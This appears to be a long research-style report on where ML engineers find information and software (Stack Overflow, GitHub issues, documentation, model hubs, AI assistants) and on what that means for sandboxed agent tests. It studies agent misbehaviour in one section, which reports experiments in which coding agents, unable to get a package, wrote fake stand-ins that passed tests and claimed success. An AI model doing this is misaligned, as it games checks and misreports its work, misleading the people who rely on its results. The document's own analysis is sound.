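Questions about language models have fared even worse. In *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models*, Alam, Mittal and colleagues (2024) collected 8,593 Stack Overflow posts about them and classed 79% as unresolved. For questions about agents and the tools they use, 91% were unresolved. The median response time was 36.5 hours for those questions, and almost 56 hours for a topic that combined document indexing with the use of graphics cards. The subject itself probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the newest posts had had less time to attract answers and activity on the site was falling by then.

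With waits like these, posting a question would be of little use to a person or an agent in a test that lasts a few hours. Nearly all the value of Stack Overflow in such a test comes from reading existing posts, so people and agents lose little if the sandbox lets them read the site but not post on it.

### How GitHub issues differ

A GitHub issue concerns one project and often one version of it. Suppose the leaf project's training script crashes after a library update. The engineer might find in the library's issue tracker that a maintainer fixed the fault last week but hasn't released the fix yet. The engineer can then install the unreleased code, copy the fix by hand or go back to the previous version. Documentation for the released version is unlikely to mention any of this.

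Issues also explain fixes that would be hard to recognise from the code alone. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies bug reports linked to the code changes that fixed them. It notes that many of these changes come with little text, while the issues usually describe what went wrong, such as a crash during training. An engineer who searches for a symptom will therefore find the issue more easily than the fix.

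Few Stack Overflow users know any given small project, so the site is a poor substitute for the project's own issue tracker. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason for studying issues instead in *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?*. They collected 24,953 issues from 576 repositories, each containing the official code for a paper from one of ten AI conferences, and sorted a random sample of 384 by the main reason for opening the issue.

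| Reason for the issue | Share of the 384 |
|---|---|
| The code stops with an error | 23.2% |
| Instructions are unclear | 19.5% |
| The code runs but behaves oddly, for example very slowly | 13.0% |
| The user wants to extend the work, for example to new data | 10.9% |
| Questions about implementation details | 9.1% |
| A dataset, model or piece of code is missing | 7.3% |
| All other reasons, including failure to reproduce the paper's results | 16.9% |

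Ten people needed a missing dataset, nine a missing trained model and nine some missing code, so better explanations wouldn't help them. Many of the other issues are about one specific piece of research code, and often only the people who wrote the paper know the answer.

Of the 24,953 issues, 67.5% were closed. Half of these were closed within four days, but the average was 47 days, and the slowest took more than two years. In 40% of the closed issues, the person who opened the issue also closed it. Yang and colleagues infer that the discussion helped these people find a solution, but some may have given up. Twelve percent of all issues typically drew no response from anyone except the person who opened them.

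Repositories with more contributors didn't close issues faster. Company repositories had 41 contributors on average and academic ones about two, yet both closed a little under 60% of their issues and took between six and seven weeks on average to do so. Company repositories also received more than ten times as many issues, which probably took up the extra contributors' time.

The issue trackers of large libraries contain fewer questions. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks*, gathered 38,742 issues about language models from January 2023 to April 2025. The issues came from three general ML libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, and eight toolkits for training or running language models. Seven volunteers classed 66% as bug reports, 32% as requests for features or compatibility, and only 1.4% as questions. Questions are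 probably rarer there because large projects have more documentation and often a separate forum. The two studies also use different categories. Yang and colleagues sorted issues by what the user experienced, and a crash that Mu and colleagues would call a bug might be the user's own mistake.

Most of the 542 questions in Mu and colleagues' collection were about things that vary with software version and hardware. About 30% were about unexpected software behavior, 27% about installation, and 27% about moving a model to different hardware or tools. Only 15% were about ordinary use, such as how to start training on several graphics cards.

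Trackers can grow quickly. For vLLM, a toolkit for running language models, the collection has 1,220 issues from 2023, 8,423 from 2024 and 3,903 from the first four months of 2025. A copy of the tracker from the end of 2023 would contain only 9% of these issues. Many of the later ones concern models and features that didn't exist in 2023, so searching the old copy wouldn't turn up a substitute for them.

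Companies that sell access to their models often run their own forums. Alam and colleagues also analysed 26,474 questions from OpenAI's developer forum. Troubleshooting questions were the most common kind, whereas people on Stack Overflow mostly asked how to do something. More than half of the forum questions got fewer than three replies, but the forum doesn't mark accepted answers, so this doesn't show how many were solved. Up-to-date help matters especially for these services, because engineers can't keep using an old version once the company withdraws it, the way they usually can with a library.

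### What documentation supplies and leaves out

Documentation usually includes reference pages, installation instructions, guides, worked examples and notes on what changed in each version. In principle, it could answer many of the questions people post. Alshangiti and colleagues defined implementation questions, which made up 66% of their sample, as those that either a library's documentation or an experienced user could answer. If the documentation answered even half of these, a good offline copy in the sandbox would answer about a third of the questions in the sample.

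But people often ask because the documentation is inadequate. *Documentation of Machine Learning Software* (2020) classed 16.6% of a random sample of 500 TensorFlow questions as related to documentation. The most common trigger, at 24.8%, was an example from the documentation that the user couldn't reproduce. Another 12.9% arose because the documentation didn't explain enough about how to implement or use something.

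Readers' backgrounds are part of the problem. *One Documentation Does Not Fit All* points out that software developers have traditionally written documentation for other developers, while many people who use ML libraries come from other fields and have little software engineering experience. TensorFlow's maintainers have tried to write for different groups of readers, but the paper concludes that the documentation still doesn't support these groups well.

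Other gaps affect experts as well. Mu and colleagues found complaints about missing lists of required software, undocumented default settings and unstated hardware requirements. Yang and colleagues report that the documentation of AI repositories sometimes names required packages without giving their versions, which can cause errors. Even a complete reference page may not help much. Many scikit-learn functions have a long list of optional settings. The page can describe what each one does, but the engineer wants to know which values suit a particular dataset, such as 4,000 photographs of leaves.

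Incomplete documentation is better established as a cause of questions than outdated documentation. An example may fail because the library has since changed or because the reader made a mistake, and the figure of 24.8% doesn't separate the two.

### Code that ends up in notebooks

Data scientists and ML engineers do much of their early work in Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine short blocks of code with their results. Koenzen, Ernst and Storey (2020), in *Code Duplication and Reuse in Jupyter Notebooks*, watched eight students work in notebooks on three small tasks, such as calculating a standard deviation or drawing a histogram. The students spent between 8% and 31% of their time browsing, with an average of 18%. Tutorials accounted for 35% of the sites they used, documentation for 32% and Stack Overflow for 14%.

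In Arya and colleagues' diary study, by contrast, programmers opened far more forum posts than reference pages. The difference probably comes from the tasks, although both samples are tiny. Koenzen and colleagues' students knew what they wanted to calculate and needed the name of a function, which they could find on a reference page in seconds, while the programmers in the diary study were learning something new.

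Koenzen and colleagues had also put full solutions to the tasks in a repository and linked to it in the instructions. Some students looked, but nobody used the solutions, because retrieving them from the repository's history seemed like more work than doing the task. Half of the students didn't even reuse their own code from the first two tasks for the third, which combined the two. Retrieving the solutions would take much less effort for an agent that can search a repository's history in a second.

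*On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looked for copying by comparing 3.8 million blocks of notebook code with 4.2 million from Stack Overflow. (This is a different team from the one that studied AI repositories.) It found 1,097,470 pairs in which the blocks were at least 80% similar and the Stack Overflow version was older. Only 3% of the pairs were exact copies apart from spacing and comments. The number of pairs exaggerates the extent of copying, because one notebook block can match many posts. The pairs involve 193,248 notebook blocks, or about 5% of the total.

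Even 5% may be too high. More than half of the matching Stack Overflow blocks came from questions, although people looking for solutions would more likely copy from answers. Yang and colleagues found that people who ask questions often paste in code from official documentation, libraries or books, and notebook authors may have copied from the same originals. The most frequent match, with 3,601 occurrences, loads files from CS231n, a Stanford course on image recognition. Students on the course already had that code, and some probably pasted it into questions when they got stuck.

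The study is more convincing on why people choose certain answers. Blocks from answers that weren't accepted outnumbered those from accepted answers by about 18,900 to 11,400. One reason was that the accepted answer used Python 2 and the notebook's author needed Python 3. The asker had accepted the answer that worked at the time, and it stayed marked as accepted after the language changed. An engineer who sees the date and the comments can allow for this, but a snapshot that keeps only accepted answers would favour outdated code.

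### An interface change, looked up in three places

Engineers often ask for help when a library's interface changes, meaning that other programs must call it differently and code that used to work stops working. *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (2023) summarises a study in which Beyer and colleagues sorted 1,000 Stack Overflow posts into seven categories, one of which was interface changes.

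Islam and colleagues describe a case from MLlib, the ML library of Spark, which spreads data processing over many computers. Before version 2.0, a program could apply a function to every row of a data table by calling `map` on the table itself. From version 2.0, it has to convert the table first, so `spark_df.map` becomes `spark_df.rdd.map`. The correction adds only four characters, but the error message doesn't include it, only that the table has no `map`.

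Suppose an engineer downloads a script from a research group's GitHub repository, runs it with version 2.0 and gets this error. A search for the message will probably turn up a Stack Overflow question about this problem, which was among the most upvoted questions on MLlib. The answer gives the corrected line, and the lookup takes about a minute. In the first days after the release, however, the same search would have found only earlier answers that recommend the old line, some of them with many votes.

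The documentation's reference pages for version 2.0 don't list `map` for tables, so the engineer can confirm that it was removed but can't see what to write instead. The release notes may give the replacement if the maintainers thought the change worth mentioning. A search engine may also lead to the pages for an older version, which still list `map` and make the error more confusing.

The research group's issue tracker could have the most useful answer. If another user has reported the crash, one of the script's authors may have replied that the script needs version 1.6, or posted a corrected copy. Either reply would deal with any other lines that version 2.0 breaks, while the Stack Overflow answer repairs only the line in the error message. But the authors may have moved on to other work and never replied.

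An agent in a closed sandbox can also inspect the installed library's source code and docstrings, which match the installed version. This is often enough when a function has been renamed or an argument is missing. It is less useful when the library still accepts the old call but now does something different, because the agent gets no error message to show it where to look.

### Which needs depend on the date

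The needs that these studies describe can be sorted by whether a fixed body of text could meet them.

| Need | Example | Would a fixed text be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a concept or choosing a method | Which measure of accuracy to use when some leaf diseases are rare | Yes, of almost any date |
| Doing a common task with a library | Loading photographs in batches | Yes, if it covers the installed version |
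| Checking what a function requires | The order of its arguments | Yes, and the installed library often contains it |
| Fixing a familiar error | A shape mismatch | Yes, in most cases |
| Adapting to an interface change | `map` in Spark 2.0 | Only if it is newer than the change |
| Avoiding a new bug | A crash that began with last week's release | Only if it is newer than the report and the reply |
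| Using a new model or new hardware | Whether vLLM can run a model from last month | Only if it is newer than the model |
| Using a company's online service | An error after the company changes its service | Only if it is newer than the latest change |

Most questions on Stack Overflow seem to call for information that stays correct over time. Islam and colleagues classed questions that arise only from a library's version as outside ML, along with installation and other problems. That category made up about 17% of the posts, so version questions must have made up less. The share of questions about creating models also stayed roughly constant from 2009 to early 2018, even as the popular libraries changed. But Islam and colleagues kept only highly rated posts, and a question about a short-lived bug rarely has time to collect five votes, so the true share of questions whose answers depend on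 the date is probably higher than in their sample.

By contrast, bug reports and requests made up nearly 99% of the issues that Mu and colleagues collected from the trackers of large libraries, and almost all of them relate to the state of the software at a particular time. A sandbox that includes Stack Overflow but not GitHub issues therefore keeps most of the stable information but lacks much of what engineers need when they work with new software.

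Whether text is out of date depends on which version of the software the agent uses. If a closed sandbox has packages from January and a frozen text snapshot from June, the snapshot can cover most interface changes and known bugs in those packages, even if the test takes place two years later. Problems arise when the software is newer than the text, which can easily happen in a filtered sandbox that allows downloads from PyPI but blocks the web. An agent that installs the latest version of a library there may get an interface newer than anything in its training data, with no way to look up what has changed. It might do better in a closed sandbox with older packages that its training data covers well.

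A snapshot taken on the day a library is released would be too early, because users need time to find the faults and maintainers need time to reply. Closed issues in the AI repositories had stayed open for nearly seven weeks on average, so a snapshot taken a few months after release would contain many more of the answers. It still couldn't supply a missing dataset or a reply to a question nobody has asked before.

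## Why ML work depends on downloading packages, models and datasets

An engineer who learns from an issue tracker that a library's latest release is faulty still has to download a different release. Engineers get working parts of a project from the network as well as advice about it, and the leaf project can't begin without those parts.

### What happens when an engineer installs a package

A package is a bundle of code with a list of the other packages it needs, called its dependencies. When an engineer runs an install command with a package's name, the installer looks it up in the registry and normally picks the newest version that suits the computer's operating system and version of Python. It then does the same for each dependency, often within limits on the version number. A single command can therefore install dozens of packages the engineer has never heard of.

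Sometimes the limits conflict. Suppose one library in the leaf project needs version 1 of NumPy, a package for numerical work, and another needs version 2. A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package, so the installer tries other releases of the two libraries until it finds a pair that can use the same version of NumPy. If no such pair exists, it stops with an error and the engineer has to replace one of the libraries.

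ML software also has compiled components that run on graphics cards. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the software for deep learning (ML with many-layered neural networks) as a stack. The engineer's program uses libraries such as TensorFlow. These rely on Python and on Nvidia's software for its graphics cards, including CUDA, which runs general calculations on the cards, and cuDNN, which speeds up neural networks. The operating system and the hardware are at the bottom. Each version of TensorFlow works only with certain versions of CUDA and cuDNN, and only on certain cards.

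The usual Python installer checks whether packages are compatible with each other, but not whether they work with the driver and the card. An installation can therefore finish without an error and still not work. One developer in the study had a card with a capability rating of 2.1 and installed a version of TensorFlow that required at least 3.0, so TensorFlow didn't recognise the card. In another case, the prebuilt version of TensorFlow 2.0 needed CUDA 10.0, so anyone with CUDA 10.1 had to build TensorFlow from source code.

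Huang and colleagues read 3,814 Stack Overflow posts and 1,763 GitHub issues and found 446 bugs that came from dependencies. Of these, 312 (70%) came from a version that didn't work with something else in the stack, 53 from a fault in one particular version, and 37 from an installation that was incomplete or in the wrong place.

These bugs are hard to trace. Developers introduced 91% of them while setting up the environment, but 52% showed up only later, during development. In half of cases, the symptom appeared in a different component from the cause. For example, 60 bugs that originated in CUDA or cuDNN appeared as errors in TensorFlow. Only 74 of the 446 people who reported a bug suggested which component might have caused it.

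Changing a dependency's version was part of the fix for 312 bugs, and adding a missing dependency was part of the fix for 53. Only 62 fixes changed the developer's own code. An engineer or agent who finds the cause of such a bug will therefore usually need to download something to fix it.

The researchers could identify where the fix came from in 137 cases. Documentation helped in 76 of these, the library's source code in 52, issue trackers in 23 and other online resources in 22. Since Python libraries usually include their source code, an agent could diagnose some of these bugs offline even if it couldn't fix them.

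The study can't show how often dependency bugs happen or how many remain unsolved, because Huang and colleagues used only closed issues and questions with accepted answers, and only those that mentioned version numbers. The sample therefore leaves out people who gave up and people who never posted.

### Whether published notebooks still run

A better way to measure how much code depends on missing files is to run other people's programs on a clean computer. For *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) tried to run 863,878 notebooks from GitHub. Only 24% finished without an error, and only 4% gave the same results as the author's saved copy.

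In *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) suspected that many of those notebooks were abandoned experiments. They tested 42,546 notebooks from repositories with at least four GitHub stars, but these did no better. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller set that accompanied biomedical papers, and put more effort into rebuilding the software each notebook needed.

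| Study | Notebooks | Software installed beforehand | Ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 from GitHub | The dependencies the author listed or, if there was no list, a bundle of over 100 scientific packages | 24.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 from starred GitHub repositories | The dependencies the author listed | 18.5% |
| Samuel and colleagues | 443 linked to biomedical papers | The listed dependencies plus any others named in the code | 13.3% |

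The samples differ too much for the rates to show a trend, or to show which way of preparing the software works best.

In Pimentel and colleagues' study, missing packages stopped 29% of the notebooks and missing data files stopped about 13%, so missing files account for a large part of the failures. Other failures had different causes. About 15% of the notebooks stopped at a name that was never defined, often because the author had run the steps out of order or deleted one. About 22% of the notebooks in the collection also contained words such as "homework" or "exercise", and students have little reason to make their exercises work on somebody else's computer.

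Installation often fails even when a notebook comes with a list of its dependencies. Of the 118,483 notebooks that had such a list, 75,059 (63%) failed during installation. In about a third of these failures, the list referred to other files that were unavailable, such as downloads from a server that no longer responded. Some lists were malformed or contradictory, and others left out packages that the notebook used.

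Samuel and colleagues tried to fill such gaps automatically by searching each notebook for the packages it loads. This solved many of the installation problems, but 384 of the 443 notebooks still failed. The code usually gives a package's name but not its version, so the researchers often had to install a version that the notebook's author had never used. Fixing installation problems also revealed that data files were missing. In an earlier attempt at the same notebooks, 243 had failed during installation and only 26 because of a missing data file. In the new attempt, 93 failed because of a missing data file. An engineer who reuses somebody's notebook is likewise likely to find the right packages and then discover that the data isn't there.

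### How engineers choose and reuse a pretrained model

For the leaf project, the engineer might open Hugging Face, filter the models for ones that classify images, and sort them by number of downloads. Each model should have a model card, a page that describes what the model does, what data its makers trained it on and how well it performs. The engineer also checks the licence, because some licences forbid commercial use.

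Engineers next check the model's size. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. An image model with 25 million weights at four bytes each takes up 100 megabytes, which fits easily. A language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, which is too much for many graphics cards, and training it takes considerably more.

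The engineer then downloads the weights and a configuration file, which specifies settings such as the number and type of layers. Without this file, or code containing the same details, the weights are a long list of numbers with no instructions for arranging them. The engineer tries the model on a few test photographs to check that it has loaded properly, then adapts it to the leaf photographs, keeping some back to measure its accuracy.

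Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users and found much the same sequence. The users decided whether a pretrained model suited the task, selected one, adapted and tested it, and put it into use. They went back a step if a model disappointed them. All 12 preferred models from a hub to models from GitHub projects, mainly because hub models took less effort to get working. Most used popularity as a sign of quality, and several who worked with text looked for models trained on suitable data, such as data in the right language.

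The 12 engineers had good reason to test several models. Ten said that model pages left out important details, and nine had found that a model performed differently from what its makers claimed. Two said they had sometimes failed to reproduce a published result even when they followed the published steps with the same data, and even the same hardware. Engineers therefore learn which model is best partly by downloading a few, training each on their own data and comparing them. An agent can't make this comparison if it can download only one model, even if it can read every model card.

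Documentation was no more reliable on the hub as a whole. The ninth most downloaded model in Jiang and colleagues' data had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) found that only 52% of 239,422 models had a card in mid-2023, and that the share had hardly risen after Hugging Face introduced tools for writing cards.

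Downloaded models also carry security risks. A model file can contain hidden malicious code, or the model itself can behave badly on inputs chosen by an attacker. Hugging Face lets organisations prove their identity, but only 199 of the 6,243 that Jiang and colleagues counted had done so. Only three of the 12 users mentioned security or privacy, so most may have trusted well-known publishers and high download counts.

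The 12 users were experienced, and each had published at least four models. Taraghi and colleagues studied a broader group by identifying 737 problems in a sample of discussions from Hugging Face's forum. The largest category was using and understanding models (14%), followed by training (12%) and memory and performance (11%). Another 8% of the problems concerned tutorials and documentation, and 7% concerned datasets. In the beginners' section, many people described a task and asked for a complete solution, often because they didn't know which model to start with.

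Most of these difficulties arise after the download, since forum users could nearly always get the files. They would presumably have complained a great deal if Hugging Face had been unavailable, so the scarcity of complaints about access doesn't mean that downloading is unimportant.

The hub grew from about 121,000 models in February 2023 to 371,000 in October 2023, and it is probably far larger now. Use is concentrated on the popular models. Jiang and colleagues found that download rates fell steeply after the most popular ones, and in Taraghi and colleagues' forum data, four types of model accounted for half of all mentions and 31 types for 90%. Those 31 types still include a great many files, because a type such as BERT, a family of language models, has thousands of separately trained versions. The popular types have also changed since 2023, so a copy of the most popular models from that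 year would be a poor selection today.

### Datasets

Engineers choose datasets in a similar way. Suppose the leaf collection has only 40 photographs of one disease. The engineer can search a hub for more, read how the photographers labelled them, check the licence, download them and convert them to the collection's format. Some of the new photographs may be duplicates, and in others the same disease name may mean something slightly different. Four of the 12 users Jiang and colleagues interviewed wanted more detail about the data behind models, because differences in how people prepare data make results hard to compare.

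A dataset can be unavailable even to someone with open internet access. Some of the biomedical notebooks needed a login for a private storage service. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists similar obstacles in published replication packages, the files that researchers release so that others can check their work. These included a missing table of coded stories, an omitted dataset on protests, and scripts that needed the statistics program Stata, which wasn't installed. Internet access would probably solve some of these problems, but not where a licence or the original researchers' permission is needed.

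A program can sometimes run on invented data, but its results are meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues describe a notebook that teaches a classification method and stops at the second of its 24 steps because a file called `Social_Network_Ads.csv` is missing. They had a language model write a file in the right format with made-up contents, and all 24 steps ran. That may be good enough for a lesson on how the code works. If the engineer in the leaf project used made-up photographs, the training script would finish and report an accuracy, but the model would have learned nothing about real leaves.

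### What memory and skill can replace

Nobody can recall a missing file the way they might recall a page of documentation, but some files are easier to replace than others.

Code is the easiest to replace. If a small package for calculating an accuracy measure is missing, an engineer can write the formula in a few lines, and an agent can do it in seconds. A large library with compiled components for graphics cards would take far longer, though parts of it may be replaceable. Weights are harder, because replacing them means training a similar model, which takes suitable data and a lot of computing power. For the leaf project, this would mean training on a very large collection of everyday photographs before starting on the leaves. Real data is the hardest to replace, because it records things that happened. Without the leaf photographs, somebody would have to photograph diseased plants.

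Code is relatively easy to imitate, so an agent can hide that a package is missing. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) tested agents that prepare a computer to run somebody else's code. When Matter removed a publicly available component from three real projects, the agent found and correctly restored it. Matter also built four small projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a company's private server. In these projects, the agents usually wrote a stand-in with the right name that let the project's tests pass but didn't do the original package's job.

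In one set of experiments, the agent wrote a stand-in in all 16 runs that had no rule against it. An instruction to report the problem instead reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system that Matter designed, with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, neither of the two models tested wrote a stand-in in any of the 16 runs.

Matter's projects were small and deliberately impossible, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary work. But they show a risk of cutting off downloads. An agent that can't get a package may use a substitute and report success, and the substitute will pass a test that checks only whether the program runs. An engineer at work would more likely ask a colleague for access to the private server.

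### Installing everything beforehand

For many tasks, a sandbox needs no network access if test designers install the necessary packages, models and datasets in advance. This is because the most popular libraries and models cover a large share of what people use.

Pimentel and colleagues ran notebooks that had no list of dependencies with a ready-made bundle of over 100 scientific packages. Of these notebooks, 31% failed because of a missing package, compared with 45% of those that came with a list. A large general-purpose bundle can therefore work better than an author's own list, though the comparison isn't quite fair because authors who write a list may use more unusual packages. Even with the bundle, nearly a third of the notebooks needed a package that wasn't installed.

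It is harder to predict which version of a package an agent will need than which package. Among the bugs that Huang and colleagues studied, the fix involved a newer version in 188 cases and an older one in 122. A sandbox with only the latest releases, or only older ones, could therefore lack the version an agent needs. Designers can avoid much of this problem by storing a frozen snapshot of the package registry and letting the agent install whichever versions it chooses. Snapshots are more practical for packages than for models, because a large model can take up more space than thousands of ordinary packages.

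Even a large selection contains only what the designers thought of. Suppose they supply the five most popular image models for the leaf task. An agent that knows of a less popular model trained on plant photographs can't use it, so the agent gets a low score even though its approach might have worked best in the engineer's office. Designers can test the task on a few people or agents beforehand and add whatever these testers ask for, but the next agent may think of something else.

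An agent can also get hints from preinstalled files. If the sandbox contains one model trained on plants and one library for imbalanced datasets, the agent can list the installed files and infer that both are useful. An engineer would have to search the hub, read model cards and compare candidates to learn this. Designers can hide the hint by adding many irrelevant files, but this takes more storage, and the agent still chooses from a much shorter list than the engineer does.

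A working installation also lets the agent skip the setup stage, where developers introduced nine-tenths of the dependency bugs in Huang and colleagues' sample. That is reasonable if the test is meant to measure skill at training models, but it leaves out a difficult part of the work if the test is meant to show whether an agent can do the engineer's whole job.

Preinstallation can therefore raise or lower an agent's score. It makes the task easier than the real one by providing hints and a working setup, but harder for an agent with an unusual plan, because alternatives are missing. These effects may not cancel out, and their sizes probably vary by task. Evaluators could measure them by running the same agent on the same task twice, once with preinstalled files only and once with access to a package registry and a model hub, and recording which extra files it downloads.

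## What AI assistants have replaced and what they have not

An AI assistant can recommend a pretrained model for the leaf project and write the command that downloads it, but the weights still have to come from a model hub. Assistants have replaced information lookups far more than downloads. How they replace lookups matters for sandboxes because an agent under test is also an AI model. Some of an assistant's abilities work in any sandbox, while others need network access.

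### Three ways to replace a lookup

AI assistants can explain a common library without opening a web page, because language models learn from large amounts of public text, including programming advice. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stack Exchange posts were a core part of the training data for LLaMA, one of the last leading models whose makers disclosed what it was trained on. A developer who asks a chatbot may therefore get the substance of an old Stack Overflow answer without visiting the site.

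A model's memory is most reliable for subjects that many people wrote about before its training ended, and least reliable for new or rarely used software. A model trained mostly on code from before Spark 2.0 would probably recommend the old `map` line without mentioning that anything had changed.

An assistant can also search the web for the user. It writes a query, reads some of the pages a search tool returns, and composes an answer, often with links. The lookup still happens and still needs the web, but the assistant does the searching and much of the judging of sources. The user doesn't see the votes, the dates or the other results without following the links. Search engines now do something similar when they put an AI-written summary above the results.

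Many assistants can also read the project's own code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant in Cursor, a code editor. The assistant can explore a project's files, read documentation, run commands and edit code. It can answer many of the questions that Google's developers put to their company's code search, such as where something is or how to call a function. One developer asked Cursor how their own project tested a certain feature and learned of a helper function they hadn't known about.

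| What the assistant does | What it needs | Lookups it can replace | Lookups it can't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | Only the trained model | Reminders, common tasks, familiar errors, general concepts | Anything newer than its training data; details of rare software |
| Searches for the user | A search tool and network access | Interface changes, new bugs, comparisons of current models | Anything that nobody has published |
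| Reads the project's code | The files and permission to run commands | Where a function is, how other code uses it, what a script does | Why the team made a choice; facts that aren't in the files |

A coding agent typically combines all of these. Suppose the leaf project's training script crashes. The agent reads the error and checks which version of the library is installed. It recalls that such errors often come from a mismatch between the library and the graphics card's software. It then searches the issue tracker, finds that the latest release is faulty, and installs the previous one. In a closed sandbox, it could still read the files and recall the likely cause, but it couldn't search the tracker or download the older release. A person in the same sandbox would have only the files and their memory, unless the designers gave them an assistant.

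### Where developers look for answers

Stack Overflow's annual survey of developers, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but many people skipped questions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 16,664 people said where they look for answers. Of these, 83% search online and 70% ask an AI agent, so at least 53% do both. The 83% also includes some use of AI, since a search may end at an AI-written summary.

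When asked separately where to find specific answers, 72% of respondents named the people they work with, 63% the code and 60% documentation. The 72% can't be compared directly with the 70% for AI, because the two questions offered different choices. But the result fits the earlier interviews and observations, in which developers often needed information that only a colleague had. An assistant that reads code can help an engineer find answers there, but it can't tell them that a contractor mixed up two labels unless somebody wrote that down.

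These figures probably overstate how much developers in general still use human-written sources. Stack Overflow recruits respondents largely through its own channels, so developers who have stopped visiting the site are less likely to see the invitation. Only 54% of respondents answered the question about where they look, and they may differ from those who didn't. The company also sells access to its archive of human-written answers, so it has an interest in showing that people still value them.

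AI use has grown quickly. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of survey respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Our World in Data (2026) notes that the 2025 survey asked instead how often people used the tools, so the new wording may explain part of the last increase.

Agents have spread even faster. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, an April 2026 survey of 1,100 people, found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. But 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely unattended. So a typical developer is still around to answer the agent's questions, supply a missing password or point out that it has misread the data, while most tests have no one to do this.

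Few people rely on AI alone to learn. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports a February 2026 survey of almost 900 users, designed with OpenAI. In the survey, 64% used AI to learn, but only 1% used nothing else. The most common combination was AI with technical documentation (58%), and 50% combined AI with Stack Overflow. Early-career developers mostly went to AI first, while experienced developers went first to documentation (30%) about as often as to AI (29%).

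People seem to use fewer sources than before. The share who used eight or more learning resources fell from about 49% in 2024 to 9% in 2025 and 7% in the February survey. The size of the first drop is doubtful because Stack Overflow had to adjust the lists of choices to make the years comparable. The number of resources also fell among people who didn't use AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

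### Did trust in AI really jump?

In the 2026 survey, more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of that rise could come from a change in the answer options. In 2025, respondents rated their trust on a scale from high trust to distrust, with a neutral option, whereas in 2026 they chose among descriptions of when they trust AI.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
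|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone except those in the fourth and last rows. A developer who checks every line an assistant writes might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025, but in 2026 would naturally choose the first row, which counts as trust. If only people who trust AI for many tasks are counted, the 2026 figure is 23%, lower than the previous year's 31%.

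Answers to another question suggest that opinion hardly moved. The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 20.4% to 21.5%. Favourability is only an indirect measure of trust, and models improved a great deal between the two surveys, so trust may have risen somewhat. It is very unlikely to have nearly tripled. The fall in trust from 2024 to 2025 is also uncertain, because Stack Overflow added the neutral option in 2025.

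Models have improved so much that early tests of their accuracy are now mainly of historical interest. Kabir and colleagues' 2024 comparison of ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, for example, tested a model that is now several generations old.

### Why people still check

Information foraging theory helps explain why developers start with an assistant and then sometimes go elsewhere. Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of fixing the driver error in the leaf project, and asking it and rerunning the script takes two minutes. That is 0.3 expected solutions per minute, compared with about 0.17 for the Stack Overflow thread in the earlier example. The engineer has little reason to check the advice against another source, because the script will either run or crash again.

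The engineer should check the colour scaling, even though the assistant is much more likely to be right about it than about the driver. Suppose the assistant gives the right values 95% of the time, but a wrong answer leads to four hours of poor training before anyone notices. Skipping the check then wastes 12 minutes on average (5% of 240), while reading the model card takes one minute. As assistants get more accurate, fewer answers are worth checking, but checking remains worthwhile longest where mistakes are serious and hard to see, as many are in ML.

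This fits the 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify the output. It also fits an older observation by Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), summarised in *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026). Programmers preferred to start with Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but relied on sources that people had vetted when they wanted to verify something.

Of the 13,945 people who answered the question in 2026, 93% considered it at least somewhat important that an AI answer cites its sources. A link lets the reader check a claim's date and author without starting a new search. Among Stack Overflow's respondents, 64% visited the site less for simple questions, but 16% visited it more to check where AI answers came from.

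In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 75% of respondents said they turned to other people when they didn't trust an AI answer. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about AI answers that were almost right.

An assistant may also narrow what people look at. Mittal and colleagues had participants spend eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google Search, with Google's AI summaries removed. On average, the ChatGPT group did worse on a final test, especially on questions that required them to evaluate or apply what they had learned. ChatGPT tended to produce finished items, such as meal plans, while searches led to explanations of the principles. The study covered nutrition, not programming, and engineers usually want working code more than an education. The finding is still a reason for caution about lookups that decide a whole approach, such as which algorithms might suit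 a new problem, because an engineer who accepts the first pipeline an assistant proposes may never learn of the alternatives.

### The collapse in public questions

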